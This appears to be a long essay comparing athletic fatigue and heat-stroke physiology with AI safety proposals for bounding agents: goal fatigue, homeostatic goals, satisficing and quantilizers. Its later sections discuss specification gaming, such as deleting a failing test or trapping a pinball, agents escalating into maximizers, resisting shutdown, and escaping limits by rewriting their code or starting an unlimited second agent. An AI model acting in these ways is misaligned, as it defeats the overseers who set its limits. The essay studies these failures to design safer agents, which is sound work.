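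Within a single task, the evidence comes from experiments with only seven to nine people that found no significant difference. Muscles recover substantially in the first minute or two after exercise, and faster after some tasks than others, so measuring late can create an apparent difference or hide a real one. *No Critical Peripheral Fatigue Threshold during Intermittent Isometric Time to Task Failure* reports no such threshold in repeated knee extensions.

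Ramos-Jiménez and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which is that the nerve fibers respond to acid, lactate and ATP in the muscle rather than to weakness itself. During brief, intense exercise, these chemicals and the weakness increase together. During prolonged exercise, muscles also weaken because they release less calcium, a change not known to excite these fibers. So the brain could regulate the signal quite precisely and muscle fatigue could still reach a different level each time. Nobody has yet recorded the nerve signals and the muscle's weakness at the same time in exercising people.

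### Adding up the signals

The *sensory tolerance limit*, which Gandevia suggested in 2001, applies to the whole body rather than a single muscle. Hureau and colleagues describe it as a limit on the sum of the signals that reach the brain from the working muscles, the breathing muscles, other muscles and organs. The sum also includes copies of the brain's own commands to the muscles. When the sum becomes intolerable, the person slows down or stops.

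Suppose someone can tolerate 90 units of input, and one hard-working leg adds 10 units a minute. They will last nine minutes. If the other leg is already exhausted and still contributes 40 units, only 50 remain, so they will last five minutes and stop with the working leg less tired. In a knee-extension experiment, people lasted roughly nine minutes when fresh and five after exhausting the other leg, and the second leg finished with less fatigue. But the 40 units were chosen here to match those results. No instrument measures the sum, so a supporter of the theory can always assume whatever contribution fits the result. Hureau and colleagues suggest that Borg's scale might show how close a person is to the limit, but they admit that the theory is difficult to prove and that the supporting studies were designed for other purposes.

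Sidhu and colleagues provided stronger evidence that signals from one part of the body restrain another. Their subjects cycled to exhaustion, which took about nine minutes, and once a minute they bent one elbow as hard as they could. The arm became weaker during the ride, although it was doing little work. When the researchers blocked feedback from the legs, the arm kept its strength. That feedback had evidently been reducing the brain's drive to the arm muscle, even though the muscle itself was not tired.

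Breathing contributes too. In other experiments, a mechanical ventilator did up to 80% of the work of breathing during intense cycling. Effort and breathlessness increased more slowly, and the cyclists lasted longer. Some of this benefit may have come from better blood flow to the legs, since tired breathing muscles set off a reflex that restricts it.

Hureau and colleagues call the copied commands "feedforward" signals, but they reflect the brain's current commands to the muscles, not a forecast. The sensory tolerance limit therefore doesn't require prediction. It can still act before injury, because many of the nerve fibers respond to chemical levels that are harmless and normal in hard exercise. In the terms used for hot skin, these fibers give an early warning.

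### Stimulants in the heat

Other experiments change how the brain responds, without altering the nerves. Nerve cells in the brain release dopamine and noradrenaline, which affect motivation and alertness, and then reabsorb them. Drugs called reuptake inhibitors slow this reabsorption, so the chemicals act for longer. Two examples are bupropion, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

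Watson, Hasegawa and colleagues (2005), in *Acute dopamine/noradrenaline reuptake inhibition enhances human exercise performance*, gave nine endurance-trained men two 300 mg doses of bupropion or a placebo. With each treatment, the men cycled for an hour at 55% of their maximal power and then rode a time trial, once at 18°C and once at 30°C. Bupropion did not improve performance at 18°C. At 30°C, the men were 9% faster with bupropion than with the placebo, according to the review *Psychiatric medication and physical performance parameters*, and their core temperature rose higher.

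In *The effects of acute dopamine reuptake inhibition on performance* (2008), Roelands, Hasegawa and colleagues repeated the design with eight trained male cyclists and 20 mg of methylphenidate. In the heat, the drug improved performance and caused overheating. The meta-analysis *ADHD Prescription Medications and Their Effect on Athletic Performance* reports a significantly higher core temperature with the drug at 30°C and no significant effect at 18°C.

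The extra heat did not make the exercise feel harder. *The possible role of Serotonine, Dopamine and Noradrenaline in central fatigue* (2009), a conference summary, concludes that dopamine can increase the drive to continue at very high core temperatures without changing perceived effort. A rider who paces by feel would then keep to the usual perceived effort but reach a higher core temperature than usual. Effort would still serve as a warning, but the same level of it would correspond to more strain.

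In *Exercising with reserve*, Swart, Lamberts and colleagues asked eight elite cyclists to ride at a constant perceived exertion of 16 on Borg's scale. After taking 10 mg of methylphenidate, the cyclists rode about 32% longer than with the placebo before their power dropped to 70% of its starting level. At the point where the placebo ride had ended, they were producing more power, using more oxygen and breathing harder than with the placebo. The researchers concluded that the nervous system normally keeps an emergency reserve.

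The cyclists had capacity that they did not use when they took the placebo. If a brain mechanism was holding it back, a modest dose of a common drug was enough to shift the limit. The evidence for how the drug worked is weaker. Electrical activity in the muscles did not change, though it would be expected to rise if the drug had relaxed a governor that limits how much muscle the brain recruits.

The drugs also do several things at once. They may quiet a warning, make people more willing to put up with it, as Marcora would expect, or affect temperature directly. *Physical exercise-induced fatigue* describes rats that ran longer and became hotter after caffeine, which raised dopamine in a brain region that regulates temperature. The leading hypothesis was that dopamine blocked a stop signal produced by overheating, but the same review reports that dopamine is probably involved in losing heat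 through the skin. Riding faster also produces more heat, so a higher core temperature at the finish could partly result from the better performance.

Some drugs that act on the brain do not have this effect. *Time trial performance in normal and high ambient temperature* (2009) reports that citalopram, which prolongs the action of serotonin, did not significantly change time-trial performance at either temperature. The 2009 conference summary reports that manipulating noradrenaline made performance worse. These results suggest that dopamine is responsible for the effect, though bupropion and methylphenidate also act on noradrenaline.

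The contrast between warm and cool conditions suggests that overheating produces a special restraint, which dopamine can lift, but this inference needs particular caution. An effect that is significant at 30°C and not at 18°C may be nearly the same size at both, especially in trials of eight or nine people. Both groups were also entirely male, and men and women can respond differently to drugs that act on the brain. Cordery, Watson and Maughan (2012) tested bupropion in women for this reason in *The role of central catecholamines in the development of fatigue*.

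### Heat stroke without drugs

*Exertional heat stroke* occurs when heat from exercise raises core temperature so far that the brain no longer works normally. Anyone who develops it has failed to slow down in time. The heat-stroke deaths that Shephard counted among American football players show that the normal limit on exertion can fail completely. Nybo's desert cyclist came close to the same danger, and his case can be explained without a drug.

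Motivation is one likely reason. An athlete who badly wants to finish, or who is afraid to drop out in front of a coach, may feel the warning and carry on. For other athletes, the warning may come too late, because core temperature keeps rising for a while after the effort. As the brain gets hotter, it may also lose the ability to judge the danger.

Inexperience could have the same result. Shephard recounts Mosso's observation that quails take three years to perfect their migration, after which they can pace themselves over a long flight and save some energy to escape capture. If people also learn how fast they can safely go, an athlete new to desert heat will at first predict a safe pace from cooler races.

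Death counts can't separate these explanations because they don't record what the victims felt, how hard others had pushed them, or how many players on the same field slowed down and were safe. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because researchers can't deliberately take volunteers to the point of heat stroke.

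## Giving artificial agents fatigue and bounded goals

Fatigue usually stops athletes before they come to serious harm, though not always. A few researchers have proposed giving AI agents a similar restraint. An agent could tire of its current goal, or it could lose points for overshooting a goal.

### Muraven's goal fatigue

Mark Muraven, a psychologist at the University at Albany, starts from the observation that people rarely pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. In *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), he contrasts people with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that never stops.

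In his account, people compare their present situation with a goal and act to close the gap. They have many goals, arranged in a hierarchy. Someone who wants to feel connected to others may decide to make a friend and text a new acquaintance as a first step. Goals at the top often conflict. For example, the desire to feel competent can lead people to take risks, while the need to survive holds them back.

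To make progress on one goal, an agent has to suppress the others, or it would be constantly distracted. Muraven proposes that this suppression should weaken the longer it lasts, making the agent more and more likely to switch. This should happen even when the current goal is important, progress is good and nothing in the surroundings has changed. He points out that people take breaks from making art, playing video games and even taking heroin.

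Muraven gives no equations, but a simple version shows how the idea could work. Suppose the agent's current goal has a strength of 10 and a competing goal has a strength of 8. The chance of switching in any hour is the competing goal's strength after suppression, divided by the combined strength of both goals. At first, suppression removes 90% of the competing goal's strength and leaves 0.8, so the chance is 0.8 out of 10.8, or about 7%. When suppression has weakened to 50%, the chance is 4 out of 14, or 29%. With no suppression left, it is 44%, and the agent will probably switch within two hours even though its current goal is still stronger.

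This limit takes effect before any harm occurs because the designer, not the agent, expects that an agent fixed on one goal for a long time will eventually do damage. A cyclist's reaction to hot skin may work in a similar way.

Muraven also argues that goal fatigue will correct a badly specified goal in the long run, because the agent will keep turning to its other goals. That works only if the other goals are sound and the harm is slow or reversible. An agent can delete the only copy of a file in less than a second, long before fatigue makes it switch goals. Switching can also cause harm, as when the household robot in ProbGuard's example leaves the kitchen with the stove on.

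### The evidence from ego depletion

Muraven's evidence that suppression weakens comes from research on *ego depletion*, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. He helped introduce the theory in 1998.

*Cognitive Reserve?* describes how the evidence for it weakened. The first major meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covered 198 comparisons and found a medium-sized effect. But journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when Carter and McCullough corrected for this bias, the effect disappeared.

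Psychologists often express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) gives the early estimate as 0.62. With an effect of that size, a random person who has just used self-control will do worse than a random person who hasn't about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

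Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and their collaborators tested ego-depletion theory in 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect size (*d*) of only 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Critics objected to the choice of task. According to Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory*, the team thought the original tasks were too complex for so many laboratories, so it used a computerized procedure from a 2014 study instead.

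Vohs and colleagues, who included Muraven, therefore chose tasks that experts on depletion considered typical. In 20 laboratories, people crossed out letters in a text, following either a simple rule or a harder one that made them leave some letters alone. They then tried to trace geometric figures, two of which were impossible, until they gave up or 20 minutes had passed. In 16 other laboratories, people wrote a story, with or without a ban on words containing the letters A and N. They then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

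The laboratories tested 3,531 people and kept 2,461 in the main analysis, excluding the rest for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. The effect was 0.06 (interval −0.02 to 0.14), or about 52% in the comparison of two random people. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30. In Muraven's own laboratory, with 86 people in the analysis, *d* was −0.02. Including everyone tested raised the overall effect to 0.08, which was statistically significant but still very small. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, which used other tasks with 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, also found a significant but small effect of 0.10.

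One result comes closer to supporting Muraven. People who had followed the harder letter rule gave up on the figures slightly sooner (*d* = 0.15), which is what goal fatigue is supposed to cause. But they made about as many attempts as the others, and how soon they gave up was one of several measures, so the difference could be due to chance. The harder tasks also made people feel more tired (*d* = 0.24), but their performance changed little.

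These experiments undermine the evidence Muraven cites, but they can't rule out every kind of goal fatigue. Muraven wants to explain why people don't pursue one goal indefinitely, and the first task lasted 15 minutes at most. People may still tire of a goal over hours or days. The experiments also measured whether self-control on one task impaired performance on another, not whether a particular suppressed goal broke through.

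A programmer can write a rule that weakens suppression over time even if the human mind doesn't work that way. But the design would then lose the main reason to expect the rule to work, which is that the same process already keeps people balanced. That balance could instead come from needs that grow when neglected and shrink when satisfied, without any loss of self-control. For example, a person absorbed in a video game gets hungry, and food becomes less appealing after a meal.

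### Goals with a target

A *homeostatic goal* has a target, and the agent loses points for going above or below it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) argues that AI agents need to handle such goals because many human needs have this form. Too much food or heat, for example, is harmful in itself. Other goals, such as earning money, have no upper target, but each additional unit is worth less than the one before.

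Suppose an agent orders supplies for a clinic that wants 100 boxes of gloves and 100 boxes of masks. The agent's penalty is

*(100 − boxes of gloves)² + (100 − boxes of masks)²*

The clinic has 90 boxes of gloves and 96 of masks, so the penalty is 100 + 16 = 116. The agent can order ten boxes today. If it orders only gloves, the penalty falls to 16. If it orders only masks, the clinic will have six boxes of masks too many, and the penalty rises to 136, which is worse than ordering nothing. The best order is eight boxes of gloves and two of masks, which brings both stocks to 98 and the penalty to 8.

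Squaring the gaps makes the agent prioritize whichever stock is furthest from its target. If the score were the total number of boxes, any ten boxes would score the same, and the agent would keep ordering after the cupboards were full. With targets, it has no reason to order more once both stocks reach 100.

A target limits how much the agent should obtain, but not how hard it should work to reach the target or stay there. The penalty rises whenever a nurse takes a box of gloves, so an agent with no other goals would have a reason to lock the cupboard. The agent may also order too much if deliveries take three days and it counts only the boxes on the shelves. It may order the same 14 missing boxes on each of those days and end up with 28 too many, so it has to count the boxes already on the way as well.

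### Learning to act before a deficit

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, used this framework to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies stable. They describe the body as a set of variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, each with an ideal value called a set point. The *drive* is a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

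*drive = (sum of |set point − actual value|ⁿ)^(1/m)*

The constants *n* and *m* control how sharply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive.

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that is 3 units too cold and has no other need has a drive of 9. Warming up until it is only 1 unit too cold reduces the drive to 1, so the reward is 8. If the animal is also 3 units short of food, its drive starts at 12.7 and the same warming reduces it to 9.1, so the reward is only 3.7. A strong unmet need makes other rewards smaller, which Keramati and Gutkin illustrate by noting that people don't play chess on an empty stomach.

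They also proved that an agent earning as much reward as possible will keep its body as stable as possible, provided that it *discounts* the future, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let each step of delay multiply a reward's weight by γ, a number below 1. The total reward is then

*(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)*

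The agent can't change D₀, so it can increase the total only by keeping the later drives low. Without discounting (γ = 1), all the drives between the first and the last would cancel out. An agent that went through a dangerous fever and recovered would then earn the same total as one that had stayed well.

The same calculation explains how an agent can act before anything is wrong. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature was large on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

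Suppose the alcohol lowers temperature by 2 degrees two hours after the cue, and γ is 0.9 per hour. With the same *n* and *m*, doing nothing leads to a drive of 4 in the second hour, or 3.24 after discounting. If the animal instead warms up by 1 degree in the first hour, it is 1 degree too warm in that hour and 1 degree too cold in the next. The drive is 1 in each hour, and the discounted total is 1.71. Warming up is punished immediately because it moves the animal away from its set point, but it avoids a larger punishment later. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm up in advance.

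In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) point out that older theories, in which animals act only to reduce a drive they already have, can't explain such behavior. Their paper extends the model to an agent whose body changes continuously, even when it does nothing. The agent also tires, and when it is too tired it can't act until it has rested. In simulations, it learned to meet its needs well enough to survive. Exhaustion is a reactive limit in this model, but an agent that learns the consequences of exhaustion could rest before reaching it.

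The agent forecasts from experience, so it has to meet a problem before it can learn to prevent it, which is dangerous when the problem is fatal. Keramati and Gutkin argue that their agent avoids extreme states without visiting them. It begins by moving up or down one unit at random, so it is unlikely to take many steps in the same direction. Each step away from the set point is also slightly punishing, which makes the agent less likely to go that way again. They simulated 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, starting 30 units from the set point, and none went further than 61 units from it.

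The result depends on small steps and on discomfort that grows gradually. Even under these conditions, a fatal boundary at 60 units would have killed at least one of the agents. An AI agent that can erase a disk with one command gets no gradual warning before it does so.

The model also depends on accurate estimates. Animals judge food partly by taste, before they have digested it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that very tasty food adds a bonus unrelated to the body's needs. With a bonus of 4 per unit of food, an animal at its set point would eat two more units, because they would raise its drive by only 1 and 3, but not a third, which would raise it by 5. The target still limits eating, but at too high a level. This resembles Goodhart's law, with taste as the proxy and nutrition as the true objective.

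### Testing language models on bounded goals

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two large language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, can keep to bounded goals. Both are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model ran every task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the rules, the full history and its latest rewards as text, and answered with a number or a pair of numbers.

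In the simplest task, each of the two models had to keep one variable near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could raise the variable by consuming something but could not lower it, so it sometimes had to wait. It earned one point per unit consumed and lost ten points per unit of deviation once the variable was more than ten units from the target. Both models mostly succeeded.

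With two independent variables, both models sometimes drove one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps, then kept raising the second variable and finished 227 units too high. In another, it increased its consumption by about five units at a time and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. No flaw in the scoring rewarded this behavior. The model's largest single step earned 325 points for consumption, when the penalty was already more than 109,000 points a step.

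The sustainability task involved harvesting a resource that regrows faster when more of it remains. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth. In one run, GPT-4o mini was too restrained. It let the stock reach its maximum of 20 units and then cycled through harvests of two, three and four units, although by the task's growth formula it could have taken five units every step without reducing the stock.

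In the final task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns. They often gave everything to one goal. Telling them explicitly to balance the goals helped but did not eliminate the problem.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied patterns in their own earlier answers or fallen back on maximizing, but they did not test these explanations. They looked for failures by reading the logs and report no overall failure rates, so we can't tell from the extreme runs how common such failures were. The experiment also didn't test homeostatic reinforcement learning, because the rewards were only text in the prompt and the models were not trained on the task, whereas the agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model learns from its rewards. The results show that describing a bounded goal to a model, even with accurate feedback, does not ensure that the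 model will stay within the bounds.

### Comparing the body with an AI agent

| Element | Athlete | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit protects | The athlete's own body | Mainly other people and their property |
| What sets the limit | Evolution, then experience | Designers, then training and tests |
| Signals available | Heat, muscle chemistry, breathing, effort | Logs, error messages, time and computing used |
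| Who may override it | The athlete | Preferably a person responsible for the agent |

The most important difference is that fatigue protects the person who feels it, while an AI agent's limits also need to protect others. A runner who ignores fatigue risks heat stroke, but when an AI agent goes too far, a user can lose files or a stranger can lose money, and the agent itself may be unaffected. An agent that protected only its own hardware and energy supply would be no safer for other people, and it might have a reason to resist shutdown.

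Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that an agent's homeostatic signals could come from a human body instead of its own. For example, a program that controls an insulin pump could treat the patient's blood glucose as the variable to keep stable. Keramati and Gutkin's equations would still apply, and the program could learn to act before the patient's glucose fell too low.

This works best for measurable harms with a known safe range. Blood glucose has such a range, but privacy and the contents of a user's files do not. A runner's brain also gets signals directly from the muscles, while an agent has to estimate other people's condition from sensors or what they report. If it overestimates how much good it is doing, it will overshoot as the animal with tasty food does, but the harm will fall on someone else.

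Another reply is that people do have feelings that protect others. Muraven lists guilt and shame among the emotions that guide behavior, and these may be a better model for an AI agent than fatigue. People usually feel guilty after they cause harm, but expecting to feel guilty can stop them from causing it. Such feelings are not reliable either. Muraven gives the example of a dictator who jails opponents and convinces himself that this is good for society.

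The source of the limit also differs. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and the shape of the drive as products of evolution. Over many generations, animals with badly set limits died or left fewer offspring. There is no comparable record of AI agents causing disasters, and we shouldn't want to collect one in the real world.

Designers can produce failures in simulation instead, as Keramati and Gutkin did with their 100,000 agents. Designers can also give every copy of an agent what they learned from one copy's failure. This is a strong reply for harms that a simulation can represent accurately, but a simulation contains only the hazards that its designers thought to include or that follow from its rules. The limits that evolved in humans have a similar weakness, since they developed before tasty processed food became easy to get. AI agents may meet unfamiliar conditions more often,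 because their abilities and tools change much faster than human bodies.

The comparison is also weak on warning signals. An athlete's early warning signals usually build up with the work. An AI agent's computing time also builds up, but it may have little to do with harm. A fatigue signal based on time would stop a harmless proof that takes days but miss a destructive command that takes an instant.

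Such a signal would be more useful where harm does increase with effort, as when a longer search is more likely to find a way to exploit a flawed proxy. Even there, a designer may not need to imitate fatigue, because a quantilizer limits the search directly by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.

Human physiology is a poor guide to who should control when an artificial agent overrides its fatigue. Athletes can push through fatigue for a prize, and Muraven would similarly let external rewards or a goal's importance temporarily outweigh goal fatigue. *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017) suggests that the agent might then be more fatigued later.

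If an agent may exceed its limit when a reward looks unusually large, a flawed proxy for what people want could make a harmful action qualify. The limit would then fail just when people needed it, and later fatigue would not undo permanent damage. A limit with no override is also risky because an agent might stop halfway through an urgent repair. Letting the agent request more time and having a person decide would be safer, although an agent able to rewrite its own code or start a second agent without the limit could avoid asking.

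## Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

Mild optimization limits how hard an agent searches for a high score, which matters because a hard search makes a flawed proxy dangerous. Goal fatigue limits only how long the agent works on one goal, and a target limits only how much it should obtain. *Mild optimization*, a reference page on the idea, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, because nothing drives it to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

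Designers mostly check a proxy against ordinary actions, so its worst errors are likely to involve strange actions nobody considered. An agent that settles for a fairly good score will choose ordinary actions more often than one that maximizes the score, so flaws in the proxy will do less damage.

The same page recommends combining mild optimization with impact penalties. An agent that tried as hard as possible to minimize its impact might exploit a flaw in how its designers measure impact, and a mild optimizer would be less likely to do so.

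### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

The obvious way for an agent to optimize mildly is to stop at "good enough". Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes as behavior organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. A foraging animal, for example, needs only enough energy to survive the night. The aspiration level has to be realistic, because in the paper's model of a satisficer that learns by trial and error, exploration never settles down if the level is too high.

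Suppose the designers of the car-painting agent give it one point if at least one car is pink and nothing otherwise. Extra pink cars earn no extra points, but the agent can never be completely sure that a car is pink, and a plan with a 99.99% chance of success has a higher expected score than one with a 99.9% chance. If the agent maximizes its expected score, it will keep using resources to repaint, guard and check the car.

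The designers could instead let the agent accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A modest plan would now be acceptable, but so would a plan to take over every paint factory in the country. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a satisficer as taking the first action that exceeds the threshold, so its choice among acceptable plans depends on the order in which it considers them. An agent that considers familiar plans first will probably behave well, but the threshold doesn't protect against one that considers powerful plans first.

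A satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer to meet its target. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself can easily reach almost any threshold this way. A commenter gave an example in which this is the only way. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer, she would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so she has to become one to meet her target.

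Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Sally could also keep her target and commit to refusing the nine, although she would then be acting like a maximizer. These objections show that satisficers won't always turn into maximizers, but a designer needs more than that, because nothing in the satisficing rule makes an agent prefer the modest plan.

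### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does specify how to choose among good plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a *base distribution*, written γ, which gives a probability to every action the agent could take. For example, γ(*a*) might be the probability that a person doing the same job would take action *a*. The designers also choose a fraction *q* between 0 and 1. The agent ranks all the actions by proxy score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a share *q* of the base distribution, and picks one of those at random:

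*probability of choosing a = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise*

An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

Suppose a coding agent has 1,000 equally likely responses to a failing test. Of these, 999 are real repairs, with scores that are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and match their true value. The other response, deleting the test, scores 101 but does 1,000 points of damage.

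| Rule | Chance of deleting the test | Average true result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base distribution | 0.1% | 49 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 1% | 84 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 10% | −10 |
| Maximizer | 100% | −1,000 |

The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does better than both imitation and maximizing, even though it had no information about which action was harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. The choice is very likely to be safe even if you can't tell whether any particular apple is rotten.

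### The bound on expected cost

The guarantee comes from the fact that a quantilizer never chooses any action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm from action *a*, which can be zero but not negative. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its harm, so

*expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ sum of (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (expected cost of the base distribution)/q*

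If a person doing the job would cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most one time in 100,000. With *q* = 0.01, the limit is one in 10,000. The designers don't have to know what the catastrophe is or which actions lead to it.

Taylor also showed that no other rule does better under this kind of guarantee. If the designers know only the average cost of the base distribution, they must allow for the possibility that all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised the most. To keep the worst-case expected cost within 1/*q* times that average, the agent must not raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/*q*. Within that limit, it earns the highest expected score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions by the full factor until it has no probability left to assign, as a quantilizer does.

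The bound is weak when harm is common. If 1% of the base distribution's actions are harmful and those actions are also the top-scoring 1%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will always choose a harmful action.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, also found that quantilization's guarantee applies if the proxy overrates actions, or underrates them by no more than a known amount. If the proxy can underrate good actions without limit, keeping only the top scorers may discard the most valuable ones, and imitation has the better guarantee.

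### Can anyone trust the base distribution?

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions should come from. The usual suggestion is human behavior, which sometimes includes fraud and careless file deletion, and a quantilizer can multiply those risks by 1/*q*. A distribution that treats every possible action as equally likely, which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes, is no safer, because nothing in it steers the quantilizer away from strange plans.

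The base distribution also determines whether the agent will delegate its work to a maximizer. MIRI argues that building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because a quantilizer will rarely build one if its base distribution assigns that action a very low probability. This is an improvement on satisficing, but the improvement would be smaller if the distribution came from programmers who routinely pass difficult tasks to powerful software.

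In practice, designers would have to learn the distribution from examples. An agent could then draw 1,000 actions from the learned model, score them and choose at random from the best 100. But a researcher proposing a different design, risk-averse AI, said in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The price in performance

In the coding example, restraint lowers the score only slightly, because honest repairs in the top tenth average 95 points and the best repair scores 100. On many valuable tasks, restraint would sacrifice more. Suppose only one attempt in a million from the base distribution would solve a problem. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would solve it at most one time in 100,000. To solve it reliably, the agent would need a *q* of about one in a million, but then a catastrophe with a base risk of one in a million could also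 become certain.

This is a serious objection, because people most want help from advanced AI on problems they can't solve themselves. *Mild optimization* makes a similar point about the long run. If good long-term outcomes are improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them, because the bound treats all improbable results alike, good or bad.

### Many small steps

Quantilizing each step of a long task creates a separate problem. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and a person would take each one one time in ten. The person would complete the whole plan one time in a million. If the proxy ranks the harmful step highest every time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would keep only that step and always complete the plan.

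At each step, the agent raised the probability by a factor of ten, which the rule allows. Because the limit applies to each step separately, the factors can multiply to (1/*q*)ⁿ over *n* steps. MIRI also reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Risks that don't build on each other grow more slowly. If each of 1,000 steps carries a one-in-a-million risk of an accident regardless of what happened before, the total base risk is about one in 1,000, and quantilizing every step with *q* = 0.1 raises it to at most about one in 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest against plans in which every step looks normal and only the combination is dangerous.

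The agent could restore the original bound by quantilizing whole plans. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a plan for an uncertain world has to specify a response to everything that might happen. Good long plans may also be so rare in the base distribution that the agent would never draw one.

### Tests on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In the first, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The third is video pinball, where a player can raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalizes.

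The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring recordings of people playing, so they selected whole games instead of single moves. For comparison, Carey trained an imitator on all the recordings and used reinforcement learning to train agents that maximized the proxy. The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

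The quantilizers achieved better true results than the maximizers in every game, but they did not always beat plain imitation. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer did much better than the imitator at hopping, while larger values of *q* gave no substantial improvement. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey suggests that the learned quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones and never had access to the true base distribution.

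These tasks are much simpler than the work people now give AI agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists satisficers and quantilizers among several ways to limit optimization and reports that most of these methods had not been tried on frontier systems by April 2025.

### Setting the limit by how reliable the goal is

Taylor's rule leaves the choice of *q* to the designers. In 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating the limit from evidence of how reliable the agent's proxy goal is. The agent would search harder when the proxy is more reliable.

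The coding example shows the principle. Let *k* be the average amount by which the proxy overrates actions in the base distribution. A quantilizer can raise this average error to at most *k*/*q*. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 100 − 50*q*, so

*guaranteed true result = 100 − 50q − k/q*

The guaranteed result is largest when *q* is the square root of *k*/50. In the example, the average error *k* is about 1.1, because only one action in 1,000 is overrated, by 1,101 points. The best *q* is therefore about 0.15, which guarantees a result of 85. If *k* were four times as large, the best *q* would double to 0.3 and the guarantee would fall to about 70. If *k* is 50 or more, the agent should imitate the base distribution.

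Gillen's version replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution over what the true objective might be. It measures reliability with a *generalization bound*, a ceiling on the average error a learned model will make on new cases like those it was trained on. Researchers can estimate this bound by testing the model on examples left out of its training. The agent then chooses the rule with the best worst-case result among all the objectives that fit this evidence, which is often a quantilizer. Sometimes the agent also excludes the highest-scoring options because their estimated value is too uncertain.

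This proposal resembles a governor more closely than the others do. Its limit is anticipatory because it restrains the search based on a forecast of where the goal will fail, and it adjusts to conditions as an athlete's pace does.

The forecast can still be wrong. A generalization bound covers familiar cases, and multiplying it by 1/*q* gives a worst-case bound for the agent's more selective choices. This works only if the base distribution is right and the people who labeled the test examples judged them correctly. If they consistently approved of something harmful, the measured error would be low and the agent would optimize hard for the wrong thing.

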